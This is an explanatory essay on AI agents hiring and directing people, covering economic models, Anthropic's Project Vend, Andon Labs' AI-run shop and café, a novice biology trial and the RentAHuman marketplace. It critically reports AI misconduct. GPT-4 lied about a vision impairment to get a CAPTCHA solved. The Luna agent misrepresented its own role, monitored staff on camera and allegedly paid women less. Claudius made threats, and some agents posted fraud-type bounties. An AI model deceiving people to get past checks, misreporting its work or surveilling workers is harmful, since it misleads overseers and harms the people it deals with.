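In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model a whole economy with this feature. Output comes from many tasks that are poor substitutes for each other, so the tasks that improve slowly, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. The key quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They assume that σ is below 1.

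A standard equation for output of this kind is

*Y* = (Σ *aᵢ* *xᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *xᵢ* is the amount of task *i* and *aᵢ* its initial share of the economy. When σ is one half this becomes *Y* = 1 / Σ(*aᵢ*/*xᵢ*), which is the formula for the 100-hour job. If tasks that make up 90 per cent of the economy become 50 times more plentiful and the rest stay as they are, output rises about 8.5 times. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output, so by the same formula an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

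The result depends heavily on σ. With infinite amounts of that 90 per cent, output rises about twofold if σ is 0.25, tenfold if it is 0.5, and 10,000-fold if it is 0.8. Anyone who says that weak links will hold AI back therefore has to justify a value for σ.

Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. In their account, machines improve at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do, so an economy gains each time it moves a task from people to machines. They also assume that the tasks automated next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs, where people are least productive. They link this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Carrying a box up an unfamiliar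 staircase is easy for most people, so on this view it would be automated late.

Not all weak links are physical. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. The failures on the Remote Labor Index are weak links of this kind. Jones also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its risks sooner, since damaging one link can break the chain. For example, a bad actor who uses AI to hack the financial system doesn't need to automate anything else first.

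### The reply from robots and from planning

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites two figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper: output about 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, enough to double an economy in under six years. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor written after a talk by Jones, forecasts at least 30 per cent, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. Given this wide range, when machines take over the weak links matters more than whether weak links exist.

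For physical links, that means robots. Alex Albert of Anthropic, quoted in TheZvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, said that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that general methods with more computing power eventually beat systems that people design around their own expertise. Results from a simulated two-arm robot give Albert's prediction some support. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, against 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If robots did the 10 physical hours at the speed of a person, the job would still take 11.8 hours. The gain would come from using many robots, running them at night and having them already on site. Physical processes such as concrete hardening would take as long as before.

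Better planning could lower the limit without any robots. In the 100-hour job, an agent that halved the physical hours, by combining visits or asking for photographs in place of an inspection, would finish in 6.8 hours. That is nearly 15 times as fast, a bigger gain than infinite speed on the digital part could deliver. An agent can also pick work that has hardly any physical hours. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. According to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, it screened 22 ideas and settled on a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning, which can be produced without anyone travelling. But choosing such work doesn't help a customer who needs a roof repaired, and Mollick notes that in most jobs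 using a computer is one task among many.

Poor planning can also add physical work. The 8.5-fold gain assumes that the person on site gets the right instructions and follows them. If half of all visits fail and have to be repeated, the 10 physical hours become 20 on average, and the gain falls to about 4.6-fold.

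## Experiments in which AI agents directed people

Since 2023, researchers and companies have tested how well AI agents instruct people on site, mostly in one-off trials with no baseline for comparison. Somebody other than the agent held the accounts, stocked the shelves or corrected mistakes, although press reports tend to describe the agents as running things alone. The results mean little unless the reader knows how much help the agent had.

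### The TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a research group called ARC Evals (now METR) tested whether the model could manage on its own. During the test, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether they were talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment and found the images hard to see, and the worker solved the puzzle.

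An experimenter ran the TaskRabbit account and passed the messages along. The test therefore showed that a 2023 model could make up a convincing excuse when a helper grew suspicious, but not that it could find, hire and pay somebody. The lie was also easy to get away with because the job was tiny and looked harmless.

### Project Vend: a shop in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic put its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to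 process at once.

Claudius also had an email tool for requesting physical work and contacting wholesalers, though the tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs staff came to the office to restock the shop, and the company also acted as the wholesaler without making this apparent to Claudius. Andon Labs wanted the trial to continue, whereas a real wholesaler might have asked for a deposit or ignored the message.

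Claudius did some of the work well. When a customer asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers, and it took up an employee's suggestion to sell special items by pre-order. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying many of them to sell for less than it had paid.

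Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was on the staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. This would be a handicap for any agent that hires people, since contractors can haggle too.

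On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find other restocking services. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person, at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then made a note of a meeting with security that never took place, where it supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke, and returned to normal.

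Anthropic doesn't know what caused this, though it says that parts of the set-up were misleading. For example, Claudius's instructions said it was using email when it was using Slack. The promise to deliver in person did little harm because Andon Labs staff restocked the shop anyway. In a business without such staff, customers would have waited for a delivery that nobody was making. Claudius also couldn't carry out its threat to change restockers, because it had no others to use.

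### Project Vend with more tools and more agents

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The companies gave it software to track customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius still had no way to make payments, so it had to check with a person before buying anything.

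Claudius also had a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided whether to grant requests for leniency towards customers. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight of these requests for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Sometimes the two agents chatted all night and ended up sending messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash was a poor check on Claudius because, as Anthropic points out, it ran on the same model and so shared many of its blind spots.

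Forcing Claudius to follow procedures helped more. It now had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its quotes higher and its delivery times longer, but more realistic. A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. It also made money on some of the metal cubes, and doing so became much easier once Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

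By December 2025 the business rarely had a loss-making week, and it had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The trial can't show how much of this improvement came from better models, because the tools, procedures and number of agents changed over the same period. Anthropic's staff, who were customers, had also started to tire of pressing for discounts.

Claudius also tried to hire a staff member who had reported seeing people take items without paying. It asked this person to become, in effect, its security officer and began to negotiate an hourly wage. Another employee told it that it had no authority to employ anyone and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius then said that its boss would need to approve the job anyway. Claudius and Cash were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until a staff member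 told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic concludes that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support" to deliver items, stack shelves and rescue them from awkward situations with customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) adds that the company had by then installed seven vending machines at AI and related companies, and that its staff might help an agent with ordering and restocking for a fee. A fee at least makes the agent treat labour as a cost, but the workers came from the company that ran the trial, so they were unlikely to refuse an odd request or fail to turn up.

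Anthropic also gave Claudius to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom to test how it dealt with people outside the company. The reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*, the journalist Saporiti calls it the "socialist" vending machine.

### A gathering in a park

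In the AI Village, a public project of the non-profit Sage, several agents work towards a shared goal over days or weeks. Each has its own computer, and they talk in a group chat that anyone can watch. In 2025 the organisers asked four agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents chose a park in San Francisco and invited people online, and 23 came.

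Unlike agents running a shop, these agents had no wages to offer, and nobody had to come. They fell well short of 100 but still drew 23 strangers to a park. The agents couldn't set anything up or greet anyone, so people had to host the event on the day. The guests probably came partly because AIs had invited them, and that attraction would fade if such invitations became common.

### Andon Market: hiring a staff

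In Project Vend the helpers already worked for the companies that ran the trial. Andon Labs then tested an agent, called Luna, that had to find its own workers. The company rented a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and an internet connection, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying Luna could do whatever it wanted with the place. The shop opened on 1 April 2026 and sells snacks, candles, games and books.

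Luna has run on more than one model. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* says Luna is built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an incident database entry mentions models from both Anthropic and Google, and by July Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. The results therefore can't be attributed to any one model.

The company says that Luna makes the decisions, but people still did a lot for it. The table is based on Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Moneywise, Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* and bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

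| Part of the business | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Planned the interior | Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtained the permits |
| Painting and furniture | Found painters on the review site Yelp, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review; found a contractor for the furniture | Painters and the contractor did the work |
| Services | Registered for waste collection and arranged an alarm system | Andon Labs provided a member of staff as Luna's main human contact |
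| Stock | Chose the products and the prices | Employees photographed the shop when Luna asked them to |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Andon Labs became the legal employer and guaranteed their pay |
| Working hours | Drew up the schedule | Andon Labs arranged pay when Luna cancelled a shift |
| Checkout | Added up the bill | Customers read out their purchases over a telephone in the shop |

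A separate system also checks whether Luna follows its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks them. Staff can then step in through Slack.

Of these trials, Luna's hiring of painters came closest to the parcel errand, in which an agent books a courier. Luna found strangers, gave them instructions and paid them after the job was done. It first tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, a mistake a person would have spotted immediately. It probably had trouble with a drop-down menu of countries on TaskRabbit's website.

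Luna advertised for shop staff on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. Pirate Wires spoke to a part-time employee who had worked there since the opening and was one of three people Luna had hired by August. A few hires from about 20 candidates are too small a sample to judge how well Luna chooses employees.

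Luna didn't always tell candidates that it was an AI, so one who didn't ask might have accepted a job without knowing this. When one candidate remarked that they couldn't see its face, Luna replied, "You're absolutely right. I'm an AI. I have no face!" GPT-4, in contrast, had lied when asked directly. These are two conversations with different models, so they are little evidence of what agents usually do.

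Luna's account of its own role is unreliable. It told NBC News that it handled the full business, including signing the lease, but Andon Labs had signed the lease. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's voice, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to a human "Board" when tools break or it is unsure about strategy. The post was a reply to commenters who doubted Luna's independence, one of whom had asked for logs separating its decisions from human ones. Such logs would be much better evidence than Luna's own description.

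### Managing the staff

Luna failed to schedule anyone for the shop's second day. It also scheduled a technician and an Andon Labs employee to come in early on a Sunday, when the employee wasn't due to work. At first it scheduled too few people for the busy weekend period, but changed this after a discussion with the team. Scheduling is a purely digital task, but a mistake can leave the shop closed or unstaffed, and running more instances of the agent can't fix that. The agent has to find a person who is free that morning, or someone at Andon Labs has to cover.

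Luna and the staff communicate over Slack, where Luna sets tasks and asks for photographs of the shop. The business magazine Success reports that Luna looked through security camera footage, saw an employee checking a phone during a quiet hour, and updated the employee handbook. Cameras let an agent check physical work without sending anyone, which might make it less dependent on the honesty of its staff. They also mean that the agent could watch staff for every minute of their shift.

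Success also reports that Luna paid female employees $2 an hour less than a man it had hired. This is a serious charge, but it comes from one source, and with a staff of two or three, nobody could distinguish discrimination from a difference in experience or duties. A proper test would compare a model's pay offers for many pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the false statements, the monitoring of staff and the attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. Software wrote the summary, so it is more useful as a list of complaints than as independent confirmation.

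### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, and said it believed this was the first time an AI boss had done so. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy after the shop opened, then lost track of it. For months it answered late arrivals with reassurance. According to LobsterBlog, a newsletter, Luna replied "no worries" all 27 times somebody came in late.

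Accounts of what happened next differ on how much the humans did. According to News Anyway, the lab prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation. *And finally… misanthropic*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that a member of staff also told Luna that the employee had already received warnings. Luna first recommended another formal warning, and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. LobsterBlog, citing a report in TIME, says the manager had made it clear that dismissal was the desired outcome.

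If the last two accounts are right, "AI fires human" is a poor description, because a person noticed the problem, brought up the rule, supplied the history, pushed for a harsher response and carried out the firing. Luna only agreed, and it might have agreed just as easily to give the employee another month, since the trials in the office shop had already shown how readily Claude models agree with people.

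Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, however, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and that the AI was no more ruthless than a person would have been. He also said that the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, but he saw no need to in this case. To test the decision further, Andon Labs replayed the scenario on seven leading models, which is a better method than studying one dismissal because each model faces the same facts. The company titled its post "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire".

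A later case suggests that a newer model didn't fix the problem. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue" and told them to "get here safe". A shop with one person on duty can't sell anything until that person arrives, however well its manager sets prices.

OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), another automatically written entry, says in its headline that the dismissal led to financial losses. The dismissal can't explain the losses, because the shop had been losing money since April. It matters more to the worker that Andon Labs was the legal employer throughout. In its launch post, the company wrote that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone, and added "For now." Employer liability is another possible point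 of oversight, since it concerns who would answer for a dismissal if an agent had no such company behind it.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an AI agent called Mona in charge. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Mona runs on Google's Gemini and handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Euronews (2026) also reports that baristas work behind the bar while Mona handles hiring and supplies. According to Fortune, Mona advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers without help.

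Mona was worse at ordering food. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's first week, when it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they told it the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

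These mistakes come from not knowing the kitchen. A person who had worked there would know that it had no stove and that canned tomatoes are wrong for sandwiches. Mona could have asked or kept a list of the equipment, and better records would probably prevent many such errors. Until then, the baristas also have to tell the agent what is in the room and correct its plans, which are not usually part of a barista's job. Butter-Bench, another Andon Labs study, tested how well models control a robot in an office, where the agent does not have this kind of help.

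### The accounts

None of the three businesses had typical customers. Project Vend sold to Anthropic employees from an office lunchroom. Euronews found that many people visit the Stockholm café out of curiosity about AI in everyday jobs. Both of Andon Labs' 2026 businesses struggled, even though their novelty should have helped sales.

The café had sales of more than $5,700 in roughly its first three weeks and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) appeared three weeks after the San Francisco shop opened, and bzh.life, citing it, reports a loss of about $13,000. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, so the estimate looks optimistic if the other $250 has to cover wages and stock.

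After five months, $61,186 of the original $100,000 remained, LobsterBlog reported, so the shop had lost $38,814. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. If the rent comes out of that budget, it accounts for nearly the whole loss, and the rest of the business roughly broke even. According to the headline of a Slashdot item about a newspaper's visit in September, the shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast.

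New shops often lose money in their first months, and nobody opened a matching shop with a human manager, so the losses can't show whether Luna is a bad shopkeeper or chose a hard trade on an expensive street. Andon Labs says profit isn't the point. Axel Backlund, its other founder, told Observer that people don't measure AI's abilities enough. The founders say they don't plan a chain of AI-run stores and want to find out how much independence an agent can responsibly have. But Petersson also expects AI to run companies completely one day, and the lab gets attention whenever one of its agents does something remarkable, so outsiders have good reason to ask for the logs.

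### Advice to untrained hands

All of these agents gave people jobs they already knew how to do, such as painting or making coffee. It would be a much bigger step for an agent to talk an untrained person through skilled manual work, because it could then hire almost anyone instead of searching for a specialist.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a trial that tested something close to this. Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to do a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with help from AI models or with the internet alone. Because of the random assignment, which none of the shop experiments used, the two groups should differ only by chance in talent or motivation, so a large difference in results would point to the AI.

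The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). AI help therefore made no detectable difference to whether a novice could finish.

Four finishers against five is a small basis for a conclusion, though. If AI help really doubled the chance of finishing, from 6.6 per cent to about 13 per cent, a trial of this size would miss that effect about seven times in ten by the usual statistical standard. The result rules out an improvement large enough to let most novices finish, but not a moderate one.

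The researchers later pooled the separate tasks in a statistical model, which gives more information than counting the few people who finished everything. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around this estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data lean towards a modest benefit but are compatible with AI help reducing success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers did it after seeing the main result.

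A gain on each task can greatly raise the chance of completing a whole sequence. If novices complete each of three tasks 40 per cent of the time, and success on one has no bearing on the others, 6.4 per cent complete all three. If each chance is 1.4 times as high, at 56 per cent, about 17.6 per cent complete all three. In a group of 77 that would be 13 or 14 people, but only four in the AI group finished. The real gain may have been smaller than 1.4, or limited to some of the tasks. The same few able people may also have succeeded at everything, in which case gains on single tasks wouldn't multiply like this.

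The trial suggests that written advice from a 2025 model did little to replace practice. A novice has to recognise that something has gone wrong before they can ask about it, and a model that receives only a description can't see what their hands are doing. An agent that needs people to do physical work would do better to hire someone who already has the skill, as Luna did with its painters. That is easy for painting but much harder for rare skills, because few people have them and those who do may ask what the work is for.

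The participants also differed from hired people in some ways that favoured the AI. They had a laboratory, materials and supervision, and they wanted to succeed. But the AI was at a disadvantage because the models only answered questions, whereas an agent might also plan the work, watch through a camera or check each step before the next one began.

The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, so its results can't show what 2026 models would do. Agents have since become much better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but that isn't evidence that a new model could teach laboratory skills. Only a new trial with current models could test that, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published one.

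## What people are hired to do on a marketplace built for AI agents

The shops and the café had a company behind them that supplied workers or guaranteed their pay. An agent without such a backer would have to find helpers on an open market. RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, is a human-task marketplace, a site where a person or a program can post jobs and pay people to do them. It is an obvious place to look for evidence of whether digital agents already hire strangers in large numbers.

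### How a job goes through the site

Someone who wants work creates a profile with a location, skills and an hourly rate. A developer who wants an agent to hire people can connect it to the site in two ways, both of which let software post and manage jobs without a person using a web page. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The other is an ordinary programming interface (API), which any program can use with a key that the site issues.

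*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how an agent hires someone on the site. The agent searches the directory by position and price, then either messages one person or posts a bounty, which is a job that may have places for many workers. People apply for the bounty, and the agent chooses among them. The site holds the agent's money in escrow until the work is done. The worker uploads proof, typically a photograph with the time or location attached, and the agent checks it and releases the payment. RentAHuman takes a cut and also sells workers a verified profile for $9.99 a month.

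This is similar to the parcel errand, except that a photograph takes the place of the resident at the door. Escrow protects both sides once the requester has accepted a worker, but it doesn't protect an applicant who does the job before being accepted. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, also invites people to post jobs themselves, and using an agent is optional.

### The site's own numbers

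RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. Its home page doesn't list the number of completed jobs, but co-founder Patricia Tani said in March that it was more than 5,500, according to Becher.

A profile takes little effort to create, and outsiders doubted the site's count of people for hire from the first week. Wilkins, a reporter for Futurism, found that two days after its launch the site claimed over 73,000 people but showed only 83 profiles. Soon afterwards, Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* recorded 164,457 people for hire and 81 AI agents posting jobs on the site's counters.

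*The AI story that was too good to be true* (Artificial Studio, 2026) summarises a report in the German newspaper Die Zeit about Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher who discovered that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. In February he downloaded about 500,000 profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, two-thirds of the rest contained no further information, and the total bookings column showed zero for every profile. If four in five profiles were still duplicates, fewer than 160,000 of today's 787,000 would be distinct.

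Artificial Studio sells AI tools and ends its article with an advertisement for them, so its summary deserves some caution. The data also don't fully support its claim that nobody ever completed a job through the site. RentAHuman separates direct bookings from bounties, and the column may have counted only direct bookings. Tani's figure also came about a month later, but it is a founder's claim that nobody outside the company has confirmed.

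### 303 bounties on one day

The most detailed early evidence comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a preprint by two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026). On 20 February 2026 they collected all 303 bounties that the site showed publicly.

The home page advertised 12,049 bounties at the same moment. That is exactly the total number of places in the 303 posts, since a single post can ask for 500 people to follow a social media account. Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't confirm how the site calculated its figure, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Press reports probably also counted places as separate jobs. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads that month, and Becher wrote of 590,000 workers competing for 11,300 bounties, about 50 to one. With 539,000 registered workers and 303 posts, there were about 1,800 profiles for each post.

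The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke posts priced at around a million dollars. Prices ranged from $1 to $1,000, and more than a third were under $10. Most were fixed fees, but about one in seven was an hourly rate, so the median mixes two kinds of price.

According to the text of the study, requesters filled 295 of the 12,049 places, or 2.4 per cent, though a table in the same study gives 0.8 per cent. Nine bounties, mostly social media campaigns, accounted for 194 of the 295. The text also states that 295 of the 303 bounties were at least partly filled, which can't be right, because the study lists 168 as open and another 50 as cancelled. That figure seems to be the number of places filled, mistaken for the number of bounties.

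The study also reports two totals for applications, 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table. The table's rows add up to the lower number, so the mistake is probably in the text. Either way, there were at least 100 applications for every filled place.

Only 14 bounties required somebody to be in a particular place. The study gives this as 8.3 per cent, but 14 out of 303 is 4.6 per cent. The researchers may have divided by the 168 open bounties instead, which would give the published figure. Either way, the marketplace promised to give software a physical presence but mostly offered work that people could do from anywhere.

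### Who posted the jobs

RentAHuman's server gives each poster an identifier based on how they connect, and posters can't choose it. Mehta and Deshkumar used these identifiers to sort 303 bounties by channel. Of these, 204 came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. Only 28 accounts posted the 99 bounties (32.7 per cent) that came through the two programmatic channels, MCP and the API.

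There is good evidence that software sent many of the programmatic posts. Among them, 42 per cent of gaps between consecutive posts were under a minute, compared with 17 per cent for posts made on the website. One account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds, under three display names, one of which was "Claude". Some posts asked workers to send their results to an address that refers only to the machine that opens it. A person would be unlikely to type that, but a program might copy it from its own settings. These posts suggest faulty automation, since results sent to that address would stay on the worker's own computer.

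None of this shows that software decided what to post. A person with a list of 20 errands could write a short script to post them all in ten minutes, and the record would look the same as if an agent had chosen them. An agent connected through MCP may have an owner who approves every post. An agent can also use an ordinary web browser, in which case the study would count it as a human visitor. The 32.7 per cent is therefore a minimum for automated posting, but the share posted by autonomous agents could be higher or lower. Banyan Hill's *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, an investment newsletter, missed this distinction when it took the figure to mean that AI agents seem to start around a third of the jobs.

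A few posts look like an agent's own idea. One MCP account asked for a person to meet somebody outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another, called "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, wrote "I need a body", and drew 31 applications. An account named "Cursor Agent", after a popular programming tool, posted seven jobs, apparently from inside a code editor, so an assistant may have been passing on parts of its work without its user's knowledge. But a person could have written any of these posts as a joke or an advertisement. To tell the difference, someone would need the agent's instructions and a record of who approved the post, and the site publishes neither.

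Workers had even less information about who was offering a job. Each listing has a field for the type of poster, which was "human" for 300 of the 303 bounties, including all 99 from programmatic channels. It was "other" for two and "founder" for one. Workers therefore could not reliably tell whether a person or a program had offered a job, which made it hard to decide whom to hold responsible if it went wrong.

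### Abuse, and a simple screen

Each researcher separately read all 303 bounties and marked the ones that raised a security concern. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They then sorted the marked bounties into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Bounties |
|---|---|
| Fraud involving online accounts | 8 |
| Impersonation of another person at work | 4 |
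| Gathering or checking information about places and people | 12 |
| Fake engagement on social media | 5 |
| Help with getting past login checks | 1 |
| Abuse of referral and sign-up rewards | 5 |

Most of these jobs need a person's name, accounts or phone, and few need the person to go anywhere. They are attempts to borrow a legal identity, which an agent lacks, just as it lacks hands. But human fraudsters also want other people's identities, and many of the account-fraud and impersonation posts came from the website, so these posts are poor evidence of what agents do.

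The largest class, with 12 bounties, is also the least alarming. Seven asked people to make phone calls to check facts, such as a public institution's opening hours, and another was the soft drink bounty in Barcelona. Mehta and Deshkumar rightly argue that such jobs could serve a harmful plan that the worker can't see, but so could nearly any errand. Another bounty in the class, to find and approach a named person in San Francisco, is much more worrying.

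The study gives application counts for five of the suspicious bounties involving account fraud, impersonation or logins. Four of them attracted between 35 and 87 applicants, against a median of 29 for all bounties. The arms-and-legs argument depends on people being willing to do odd or dubious jobs, and these counts suggest that many will at least apply. They don't show how many applicants would have done the work, and some may have applied without reading closely.

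The researchers also wrote seven rules, based on keywords and thresholds, to see whether a basic filter could have caught the abuse. Together the rules flagged 52 bounties, or 17.2 per cent. They counted 51 of these as real abuse and one as a false alarm.

The rest of the study does not support a result that good. The six classes add up to 35 bounties, or fewer if the two that the researchers placed in two classes were counted twice, but the screening test includes 51 cases of abuse. The extra cases probably come from the rule for bounties with many places at low pay, which flagged 35 bounties on its own. If only the 35 classified bounties were really abuse, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms, or about one in three.

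The test was also easier than it looks. The researchers wrote the rules after reading the same 303 bounties and never tried them on new ones. They say the labels were independent of the rules because they finished labeling first, but they later reconsidered two borderline bounties that the rules had caught and decided they were abuse after all. Their count of false alarms leaves out obvious spam and test posts. They acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a job to get past the filter.

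A filter that is wrong a third of the time would still be useful if a person checked what it flagged, since reviewing 52 posts from two weeks would take only a morning. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that the site was screening posts. They also suggest showing workers which channel each post came through, limiting how fast one account can post, and requiring a person's approval for risky jobs.

The study covers one website in its first three weeks, and 57 per cent of the bounties date from the first five days of the study period, when journalists and pranksters were most interested. The abstract gives $25 per worker as the median price of abuse, but that is the median for all bounties. The medians for the separate classes range from $1 to $60. The counts by channel, the prices and the poster labels come directly from the site's records and look sound. The totals for applications, filled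 places and abuse need correcting before anyone relies on them.

### People who tried to get hired

WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days in February trying to earn money on the site and "didn't make a single cent", according to *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), Ars Technica's reprint of his article. No agent contacted him, even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour.

He then applied for jobs himself, as The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts. One job offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it, but he never heard back. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. A third job also paid nothing. He concluded that the site was a "circular AI hype machine" where, in Becher's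 summary, human founders closely managed supposedly autonomous bots to promote their own companies.

A researcher on the February study had a similar experience. He applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot. The poster gained a follower, but nobody accepted his application or paid him. The study connects this with its finding that 35 of the 37 bounties marked "completed" had no filled places, and suggests that posters were systematically collecting free work. That may be so, but one unpaid job can't establish it, and posters who gave up or found someone elsewhere might also have marked their listings "completed".

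People were often involved in arranging hirings that AI agents appeared to have made successfully. Die Zeit reporter Eva Wolfangel spoke to three people who had said publicly that a bot called Memeothy hired them. According to Artificial Studio, all three had approached the bot themselves and made their arrangements in private messages on X, not on RentAHuman. When the newspaper wrote to the bot through the site, the bot took more than a week to answer. Futurism refers to the "human handlers" of one agent that took part in a publicity stunt, and reports that holding up a sign in public had become the site's go-to job.

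Some use looks more practical. Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention that noticed beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. This is a good example of what the site is for, because the agent spotted the need and only the last step required a physical body. However, it is a single anecdote, without details of how much the organisers had set up beforehand.

### The market at the end of May

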